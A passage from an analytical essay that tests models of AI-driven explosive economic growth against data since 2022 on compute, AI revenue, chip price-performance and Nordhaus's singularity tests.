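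The two loops together can speed growth up even if neither could do so alone. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in technology leads to a further 0.8 percent improvement through better research tools. With only this loop, each round of improvement is smaller than the last, and the process dies out. If the same 1 percent also raises income enough to fund another 0.25 percent improvement, the total is 1.05 percent, so each round is 5 percent larger than the one before.

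Davidson and colleagues use trends in AI progress to simulate the full automation of software research and the automation of 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Simulated output becomes infinite within six years. The 5 percent figure matters most for the debate about hardware, because it suggests that acceleration could begin long before robots can build chip factories. However, software and compute improved together over the period those trends cover, so some of the gains attributed to software research may have needed more hardware.

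Forecasters usually judge the strength of the software loop by comparing past improvement in algorithms with past growth in research inputs. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this comparison may overstate what a million AI researchers working at once could achieve, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. That would slow the loop but not necessarily stop it.

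### Work that stays with people

All of these results weaken if some jobs still need a person. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output could rise if AI made every other task practically free and people moved to the tasks that remained:

output multiplies by (1 / f)^(1 / (1 - σ))

Here f is the share of tasks that AI can't do. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is zero, production requires all tasks in fixed proportions.

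| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.33 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16-fold | 8-fold | 4-fold |
| 10% | 100-fold | 32-fold | 10-fold |
| 5% | 400-fold | 89-fold | 20-fold |

The increases in the table happen once, and then growth depends on people again. An eightfold increase could sustain 30 percent growth for about eight years, and a hundredfold increase for about 17. If automation took several decades, the smaller increases would never produce explosive growth.

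Binder uses the strictest case, with σ at zero, to argue that 20-fold growth would still be possible if people did one task in 20. Binder expects that AI would have learned to do those last tasks by then. That reply is persuasive for tasks that are merely hard, but less so for tasks that laws or customers reserve for people. Binder argues that a country that banned the machines would fall behind one that allowed them.

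Estimates of σ between capital and labour in the United States range from 0.45 to 0.87, which favours the larger increases. But these estimates come from an economy in which capital has never replaced most workers. The table also assumes an almost unlimited supply of AI labour. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI merely added nine times as much labour to every task, output could rise at most tenfold. They estimate that all the world's hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, so building chips would be a bottleneck even with perfect software.

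The Foundation for American Innovation argues that production has to end in consumption, and that profits would collapse if owners spent all their income on more capital. Binder's figures count physical output instead of its market value, so falling prices wouldn't change them. It is unclear whether anyone would want that many machines, though governments in an arms race might. Binder estimates that an economy that consumes half its output would still double about every 20 months.

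### Energy and raw materials

Metals limit growth only slightly in Binder's model. Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, and mines for other ores about 1.5 times as much. These increases would lower the growth rate by about 2 percentage points, because mining is a small part of the economy.

Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large as today's would use up most of the remaining reserves with current methods. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. Switching entirely to solar power with a few hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, and switching to nuclear power would lengthen it to 17.

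The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how far engineers could relax this constraint. Today's solar farms take about a year to produce the energy used to build them, largely because they are designed to survive outdoors for 25 years. Panels that only need to last a year can use far less material. Binder designs such a system on paper, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, and calculates that it could produce the energy used to build it in about ten days. Allowing for factories and delays, Binder finds that the energy supply could double in 16 days.

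This is a calculation of what physics and known materials permit. The design uses a type of solar cell that nobody makes on a large scale. The cells would need more caesium and iodine than current reserves contain once total power reached about 100 terawatts, which is five or six times today's level and only two or three doublings away. Substitutes probably exist, but each would need its own development.

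Energy eventually limits growth. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip production could grow by about five orders of magnitude, or roughly 17 doublings, using energy captured on Earth. If the learning rate is 20 percent and the first doubling takes one year, the formula implies that all 17 would take just under five years. Limited energy therefore affects how long an explosion could last, but would not prevent one from starting.

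### The time it takes to build

A factory produces nothing until it is finished. At ordinary growth rates the delay hardly matters, but if the economy doubles every ten months, money tied up for two years in a building site misses more than two doublings. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* illustrates this with an economy that has a single type of capital:

growth rate = (yearly output per unit of capital) · e^(-growth rate · delay)

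The table starts from capital that reproduces its own value in a year, then makes it cheaper.

| Cost of a machine | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Starting cost | 8 months | 12 months |
| One eighth | 1 month | 3.5 months |
| One sixty-fourth | 4 days | 7 weeks |

Cutting the cost to an eighth makes growth eight times as fast if there is no construction delay. With a delay, the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the saving, so each further cut has less effect. Growth still accelerates under Wright's law, but it no longer reaches infinity in a finite time. Construction delays are therefore a stronger objection to the most extreme forecasts than to a first doubling time of about a year.

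Builders might shorten the delays too. Tesla completed its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. The average delay is only about half the construction time, because materials arrive throughout the project. But concrete still has to set, and new chip factories need time to raise their yields.

Chip factories may be the hardest case. One reader of Binder's series argued that making advanced chips would be the main bottleneck because the supply chain is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small fraction of the capital required and that the industry could compensate for long lead times by expanding more. That may be true in the long run, but a small industry can still slow a large one, as memory makers did in 2026.

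### When learning flattens

The derivation assumes that the learning rate stays constant for as long as growth lasts. Some industries already have little room left to improve. The best iron and aluminium plants use no more than about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. A self-copying economy needs a great deal of metal, so part of its cost would behave like the half that never gets cheaper in the earlier example.

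As with chips, experience may not carry over to new products. The Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of a pizzeria that gets better at making pizza until customers tire of it and want hamburgers. Much of what the pizzeria learned is then useless. An economy of machines would have less of this problem than one that serves consumers, because it could keep making similar equipment.

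Binder's historical tables show that, if labour had been free, the American economy of 1947 could have copied itself more than twice as fast as the economy of 2017. Manufacturers gained experience over those seventy years, but they used it mainly to save labour, often by installing more machinery. A product's dollar cost can therefore fall as Wright's law predicts while the amount of capital needed to make it rises.

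This weakens any forecast that applies a price-based learning rate to machines making machines. Learning may still be possible, because companies had little reason to save capital when workers were expensive. If labour became nearly free, they could return to some of the older methods, build simpler equipment and do without offices. Binder estimates that such changes would reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months, without new technology. But most of these changes could happen only once, so they would shorten the first doubling without increasing the learning rate.

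### A better learner

AI might learn more from each machine it builds than people do. It isn't obvious whether this would make the learning curve steeper or only move the economy further along it.

If AI learns ten times as much from each unit, then at a learning rate of 20 percent, costs eventually fall to about half of what they would otherwise have been at the same level of production. After that, each doubling of production again cuts costs by 20 percent, because experience also doubles.

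A permanently steeper curve has the stranger implication that AI's advantage over people must keep growing for as long as production does. Suppose costs fall by 20 percent per doubling of production when people do the learning and by 30 percent when AI does. After a thousandfold increase in production, AI has learned as much from each unit, on average, as people would from about 60. After a millionfold increase, it has learned as much from each unit as people would from almost 4,000.

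Such ratios are possible if people eventually stop improving and AI doesn't. A group of children building robots might never get beyond a crude and expensive model, however many they made. Knowledge can also replace trial and error, as when an engineer calculates the strength of a bridge instead of building several to find one that holds. If AI discovered research methods as useful as that, the learning curve could look steeper for a long time.

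For the first thousandfold increase, the one-off gain from learning ten times as much per unit has a larger effect than a steeper curve. If the first doubling would otherwise take one year, the one-off gain cuts the time for ten doublings from 4.5 years to about 2.4, while a steeper curve of 30 percent cuts it to 3.2. Neither calculation includes construction delays, which a faster learner could shorten only as far as the physical work allows.

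## AI growth since 2022 compared with hardware costs

The growth models disagree most about an economy in which AI does nearly all the work, and no such economy exists yet. The short-run bound, however, applies to every year. It implies that AI activity should grow no faster than compute gets cheaper, and the boom since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 has lasted long enough to test this.

### Growth rates side by side

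Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The estimate counts chips sold, including any that have not yet reached a data centre. It leaves out makers other than Nvidia and Google before 2024 and does not subtract chips that have worn out. Epoch expects these omissions to matter little, because the other makers produced less than a tenth of the total and new chips far outnumber old ones.

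The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

Much of this hardware goes to the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud services. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that their capital investment rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and was on course for $770 billion over the year. Their spending is growing by about 70 percent a year, according to a summary by clawdbytes (2026) of Epoch's research. These budgets also cover buildings and ordinary servers, so they are only a rough measure of spending on AI hardware.

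AI developers rent much of their compute from those companies, and the developers' bills have grown faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Revenue has grown faster still. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent to about 47 percent, but at 47 percent a quarter, revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year.

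Some of Anthropic's customers would otherwise have paid a rival, so the combined revenue of the leading companies is a fairer measure of AI activity than Anthropic's alone. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), counted $100 billion of annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) for OpenAI and Anthropic together by July 2026. Press reports a year earlier had put OpenAI's at about $12 billion and Anthropic's at $4–5 billion, so the total grew about sixfold.

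| | Yearly growth factor | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | 12 | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | About 6 | July 2025 to July 2026 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4 | 2023 to 2026 |
| AI computing capacity | 3.3 | Since 2022 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3 | Trend as of late 2026 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 | Since 2024 |
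| Hyperscalers' capital spending | 1.7 | Trend as of mid-2026 |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.5 | 2023 to 2025 |
| World economic output, after inflation | 1.03 | Typical recent year |

### More spending and cheaper compute

Compute sales can grow because buyers spend more or because each dollar buys more:

growth in compute sold = growth in spending · growth in compute per dollar

Sales grew 2.5-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold, so spending must have grown 2.5 / 1.49 = 1.68-fold a year. This is close to the 70 percent growth in the hyperscalers' budgets, which come from company accounts rather than chip estimates. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 57 percent of sales growth since 2024 and cheaper compute for 43 percent.

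Nvidia's sales allow the same calculation year by year. The table shows totals of Epoch AI's estimates for the first nine months of each year, with all chips converted to the number of H100s that would do the same work.

| January to September | Compute sold (H100 equivalents) | Spending on the chips | Spending per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.65 million | $17.7 billion | $27,400 |
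| 2024 | 2.09 million | $57.4 billion | $27,500 |
| 2025 | 5.97 million | $104.3 billion | $17,500 |

Sales of compute grew 3.2-fold from 2023 to 2024, and all of that growth came from higher spending. From 2024 to 2025 they grew 2.9-fold, with spending up 1.8-fold and compute per dollar up 1.6-fold. Higher spending accounts for about 80 percent of the growth over the two years. These figures assume a single, constant price for each type of chip.

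Cumulative production multiplied faster in the first year than in the second, but compute got cheaper only in the second, which fits poorly with a simple version of Wright's law. The switch to Nvidia's Blackwell chips probably explains this pattern. Two years of data cover roughly one product cycle, which is too little to show whether production or time brought the improvement.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the performance of each chip both growing 1.6-fold. Better chips therefore account for half of that growth. But the newer chips also cost more, so the performance a fixed budget can buy has grown more slowly than performance per chip.

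### The price of a fixed level of performance

Better software can let AI do more with the same hardware. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the combined effect of better software, better chips and competition on the cost of using AI. The study picks a score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and finds the cheapest way to reach it at different dates since 2023. It compares the cost of answering a question rather than the price of a token, so it includes the cost of very long chains of reasoning even when each token is cheap.

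The cost of a given score fell about 47 percent a quarter. That leaves 0.53⁴, or about 8 percent, of the original cost after a year, which is the 13-fold yearly decline. Roodman and Bye give an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75 percent at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, around 725 times less.

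The cost fell more slowly for game puzzles, by 7- to 10-fold a year, and faster for mathematics, by 16- to 19-fold. For a given level of performance, the decline also slows over time, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium before competition removes it. If so, some of the early drop comes from shrinking profit margins. Even the later rate is about three times the yearly gain from hardware.

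An earlier Epoch AI study of six benchmarks found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The study used prices per token, and its fastest declines covered less than a year, so Roodman's narrower range is more credible as a trend.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a far slower decline based on a different method, a price index like those that statistical agencies use for computers. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability scale, estimated how list prices vary with capability, and tracked the monthly change in price at a given capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, this price per token fell about 40 percent a year. Following the price of each existing model would have shown a fall of only 7 percent, because companies rarely cut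 the price of an old model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

Zhu also reviews other estimates, including one by the OECD and one by Gundlach and colleagues, who looked at the price of a given level of benchmark performance. The OECD figure below is a fall of about 80 percent over 22 months, converted to a yearly rate.

| Study | What stays the same | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
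| Epoch AI | Score on one of six benchmarks | 9- to 900-fold |
| Roodman | Score on one of five benchmarks | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark performance | 5- to 10-fold |
| OECD | Model characteristics, all types of AI | 2.4-fold |
| Zhu | Position on a capability scale | 1.7-fold (1.1 to 2.4) |

Most of the gap between Roodman's and Zhu's figures probably arises because Roodman tracks the price of the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu tracks the whole range of models on sale, many of which may have few customers. Suppose ten equally capable models each cost $1 and one of them is replaced by a model that costs 10 cents. The cheapest price falls by 90 percent, while the average falls by 9 percent. Roodman's figure describes what a customer can save by always switching to the cheapest adequate model.

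Zhu's estimate also depends on which benchmarks are included. Six of them showed signs that newer models had seen the questions during training. Excluding those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but under two of Zhu's three statistical treatments it reduced the measured price decline by 0.40 to 0.51 a year on the logarithmic scale, about as much as the main estimate itself. Any study that relies on benchmark scores, including Roodman's, could overstate progress for the same reason.

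Dividing the price decline by the hardware gain leaves the part due to software and margins. With Roodman's figure, that part is 13 / 1.49, or almost 9-fold a year. With Zhu's, it is only 1.1-fold, so cheaper hardware alone could explain most of the fall. The index also stopped falling between January and July 2026, while a shortage was pushing up chip rents, which suggests that AI prices still depended on hardware.

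*How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* gives another reason to think that software's contribution is smaller than the headline figures. Prices have fallen much less for open-licence models, which any cloud company can run. Competition among those companies keeps prices near cost from the start, so there is less markup to lose later.

### Company losses and the cost of finished work

One reader of Roodman and Bye's summary objected that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for part of the price decline. As of December 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. Its projected costs, excluding items such as depreciation, were about 2.2 times its revenue.

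If Anthropic had raised every price 2.2-fold to break even and kept all its customers, this one-time correction would have cancelled only about four months of the 13-fold yearly decline. The objection also holds only if losses grow relative to revenue, and Anthropic's shrank, with an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3 percent of revenue, in the third quarter of 2026. The two profit measures differ somewhat, but an index that added losses to prices would probably show Anthropic's costs falling faster than its prices over that period.

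A company that uses AI for work also pays for failed attempts, for software that checks the results and for a person who approves them. If a job needs $10 of AI and $10 of human review, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI cuts the total from $20 to $10.77 in the first year. Another 13-fold fall cuts it only to $10.06. Further falls in the price of AI would barely reduce the cost of the job unless AI takes over the review too.

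There is little data on how the price of finished work has changed. Zhu found no established decline in the quality-adjusted price per completed task, but the data are weak. Zhu applied token counts from the summer of 2026 to all earlier months and included only 14 of the 87 models that defined the lowest costs in Epoch's data. Zhu acknowledges that these data can't be used to test the 13-fold figure. The benchmark result therefore holds for benchmark questions, but the trend for finished work remains unknown.

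Falling prices for older AI abilities may also do little to make the newest ones cheaper. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that developers increasingly improve AI by letting it think for longer, which makes every use more expensive, and that this cost, unlike the cost of training, can't be spread over more customers. Epoch AI replied that such costs are significant in the short run but don't persist, because the price of reaching any given capability drops quickly. Both claims can be true. Each new ability may be expensive for only a year or two, but companies that always want the newest one will always pay near the top price, and their use of AI will depend heavily on how much compute they can get.

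### Whether software gains need more compute

Neither bound matters much if software keeps improving after compute stops growing. Compute and software have improved together for more than a decade, so the trends alone don't show whether software would keep improving without more compute. Steady growth makes it hard to distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law for a similar reason. Three studies from 2025 used other methods.

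Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), started from an estimate that better algorithms had made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models and measured how much worse the models became. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others from the research literature for less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the design it replaced grows with the amount of compute, so developers would have gained far less from it if compute had stayed at its 2012 level.

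Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute researchers needed to develop 36 innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100 chips, or to the compute used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. But the compute needed for the more compute-intensive innovations doubled every year.

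These findings are more compatible than they seem, because researchers can often discover an idea on a few chips, but its benefit depends on how much compute developers later apply to it. If compute stopped growing, researchers would probably keep finding new ideas for some years, but a smaller share of them would deliver gains as large as the transformer's.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, using data on staff, wages and research compute at four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour substitutes easily for compute, so a large workforce of AI researchers could keep improving software on a fixed stock of chips. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow with the size of the leading models, labour and compute became strong complements, and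 more researchers would be of little use without more chips. The data were not enough to determine which assumption is right, so the answer depends on which one is used.

The transformer result gives some reason to prefer the second assumption for the largest gains, since it shows that small experiments can be very misleading about what works at scale. The price of established abilities depends less on new compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with far fewer chips than its American rivals, released one of the models behind the drop in Zhu's index in February 2025, but it was catching up with abilities that others had already demonstrated on larger budgets.

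### The short-run bound against the record

Computing capacity grew much faster than the short-run bound allowed. It grew 3.3-fold a year, while price-performance grew about 1.5-fold. At a constant budget, the improvement in chips from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 would have multiplied the compute bought per year by 1.49³, or 3.3. Capacity grew that much in a single year and about 36-fold over the three years.

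It failed because its main assumption, that budgets stay roughly constant, was false. Investors and customers were willing to spend far more on AI each year. Chip prices did not prevent this, since spending on AI hardware started as a tiny part of the economy.

A defender of the bound could also count software progress. If the price of a given performance falls 13-fold a year, AI activity could grow 13-fold a year on a fixed budget, and the sixfold growth in revenue would not exceed the limit. But most of that limit would come from software, so it would no longer support the claim that slow hardware progress keeps AI growth slow. With Zhu's figure of 1.7-fold, revenue growth exceeds the limit even when software is included.

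Revenue is an imperfect measure of activity because higher prices can raise it without any more work being done. Here it probably understates the growth in activity, because the price of a given capability fell while revenue rose. Part of the revenue growth also came from earning more per dollar of compute. Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in a year. If its compute bill followed its trend and grew fourfold, each dollar of compute brought in about three times as much revenue. Anthropic may have moved chips from research to serving customers, served customers more efficiently or earned higher margins.

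AI developers' use of compute can also grow faster than the total supply for a while if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute does not go to the leading developers. But if a company uses a tenth of the world's AI compute and its use grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, it will need the entire supply in about five years. There are already signs of competition for compute. Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from its rival xAI, plus part of a second, for up to $15 billion a year, according to clawdbytes.

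### The spending share and the long-run bound

The long-run bound applies only once spending on AI hardware stops rising as a fraction of the economy, which has not happened yet. Epoch AI reports that AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or a little under 1 percent of world output. This total includes buildings and power equipment, so the share for hardware alone is lower.

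If AI capital spending kept growing 70 percent a year while world output grew 5 percent a year, before adjusting for inflation, AI spending as a share of output would rise by more than 60 percent a year. Starting from 1 percent, the share would reach 10 percent in about five years and 25 percent in under seven. The world now invests roughly a quarter of its output in everything combined. AI's share must therefore level off within a decade or so, and could level off much sooner, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

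AI companies have already committed to part of the next increase in spending. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic disclosed in its filing about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. These commitments fall due over many years, but Anthropic can probably meet them only if its revenue keeps multiplying.

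The same filing shows that Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter and a loss in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Investors became more cautious. An index of chip-company shares fell by a quarter in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters reported worries about financing and about the returns on AI spending.

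Investment can continue when share prices fall, because cloud companies pay for much of their construction with profits from other businesses. But lower share prices make borrowing and issuing shares more expensive for other companies. If lenders and shareholders stopped funding growth in spending, the bound would begin to apply even at a share of 1 or 2 percent.

However, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing faster than the capacity to produce them, which suggests that buyers would have used more compute in 2026 if they could have got it. The speed at which factories could expand was therefore a stronger limit on that year's growth.

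When the share levels off, the best evidence about the bound will be the price of compute two or three years later. The bound is loose if chips are still getting about 30 percent cheaper a year by then, and tight if the improvement has slowed sharply. The slowdown in chip sales after 2023 can't be used as an early test, because spending kept growing by more than half each year and Nvidia switched to a new generation of chips during that period.

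### Why ordinary economic growth proves little

World output still grows about 3 percent a year. AI is too small to affect that figure noticeably, so the figure is not evidence that hardware costs are holding AI back. The sixfold rise in revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic added about $83 billion, or about 0.07 percent of world output of around $120 trillion. That is well within the usual revisions to economic statistics.

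Both kinds of growth model predict ordinary growth at this stage. In the model where output pays for compute, compute's effect on growth depends on its share of output, a. If a is 0.01, close to the present spending share, and other growth is 1.5 percent a year, total growth is 1.52 percent with a learning exponent of 0.3 and 1.58 percent with an exponent of 0.8. The two exponents would lead to very different growth rates once AI did most of the work, but today the difference is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

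An upper limit on growth is also hard to confirm by observing growth below it. World output growth of 3 percent a year would be just as consistent with a limit of 30 percent as with a limit of 4 percent.

Official statistics can give a misleading impression of progress. Growth of 70 percent would have raised hyperscalers' investment by about $320 billion in 2026, or just over 0.25 percent of world output. National accounts count this as output when companies build the data centres, whether or not anyone later uses them productively. The accounts may also miss part of AI's benefit, since a customer who gets a $100 service for $1 adds only $1 to measured spending.

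If revenue grew sixfold in each of the next two years, it would reach $3.6 trillion by July 2028. That is about as much as world output now grows in a year, so economists could hardly overlook it. Anthropic's slower third quarter makes this less likely, but even if revenue only tripled each year, it would reach the same level by about the end of 2029.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Because total output reacts so late, Nordhaus looked for earlier signs. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he defined a singularity as a point after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate without limit. That outcome depends mainly on whether computing can substitute for other inputs. If it can, computing takes a growing share of spending as it gets cheaper, and the fastest-improving part of the economy comes to dominate. Otherwise, its share shrinks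 and the slowest-improving parts hold growth back.

Nordhaus looked, mostly in American data, for several signs that should appear before a singularity. Productivity growth should speed up, capital should take a rising share of income at the expense of wages, and the stock of capital should grow faster than output. Information technology should also make up a growing share of that capital.

Most of the tests were negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of total capital were both rising, but so slowly that extending the trends put a singularity about a century or more away. Most of the paper's data predate the AI boom, so its conclusion applies to an economy in which computers helped workers and seldom replaced them.

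The figures since 2022 would most clearly change the result for information technology's share of new capital. Investment in AI hardware and data centres is growing many times faster than the economy, so that share must be larger than it was in Nordhaus's data. Extrapolating the old trend for a century no longer gives a reasonable forecast for this test. Productivity and wages respond more slowly, and growth in world output has not accelerated so far.

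Even the evidence for a singularity is ambiguous. Since 2024 the amount of AI compute sold has grown 2.5-fold a year, while its price has fallen by a third a year. The ratio of these rates, measured in logarithms, suggests that each 1 percent fall in price raises purchases by 2.3 percent, which is the strong response that a singularity requires. But AI also became much more useful, so buyers would have wanted more compute even at a constant price. In 2026 they kept buying more while rental prices rose. The calculation attributes all of the extra demand to cheaper hardware, which is the same kind of error that Nordhaus found in learning curves.
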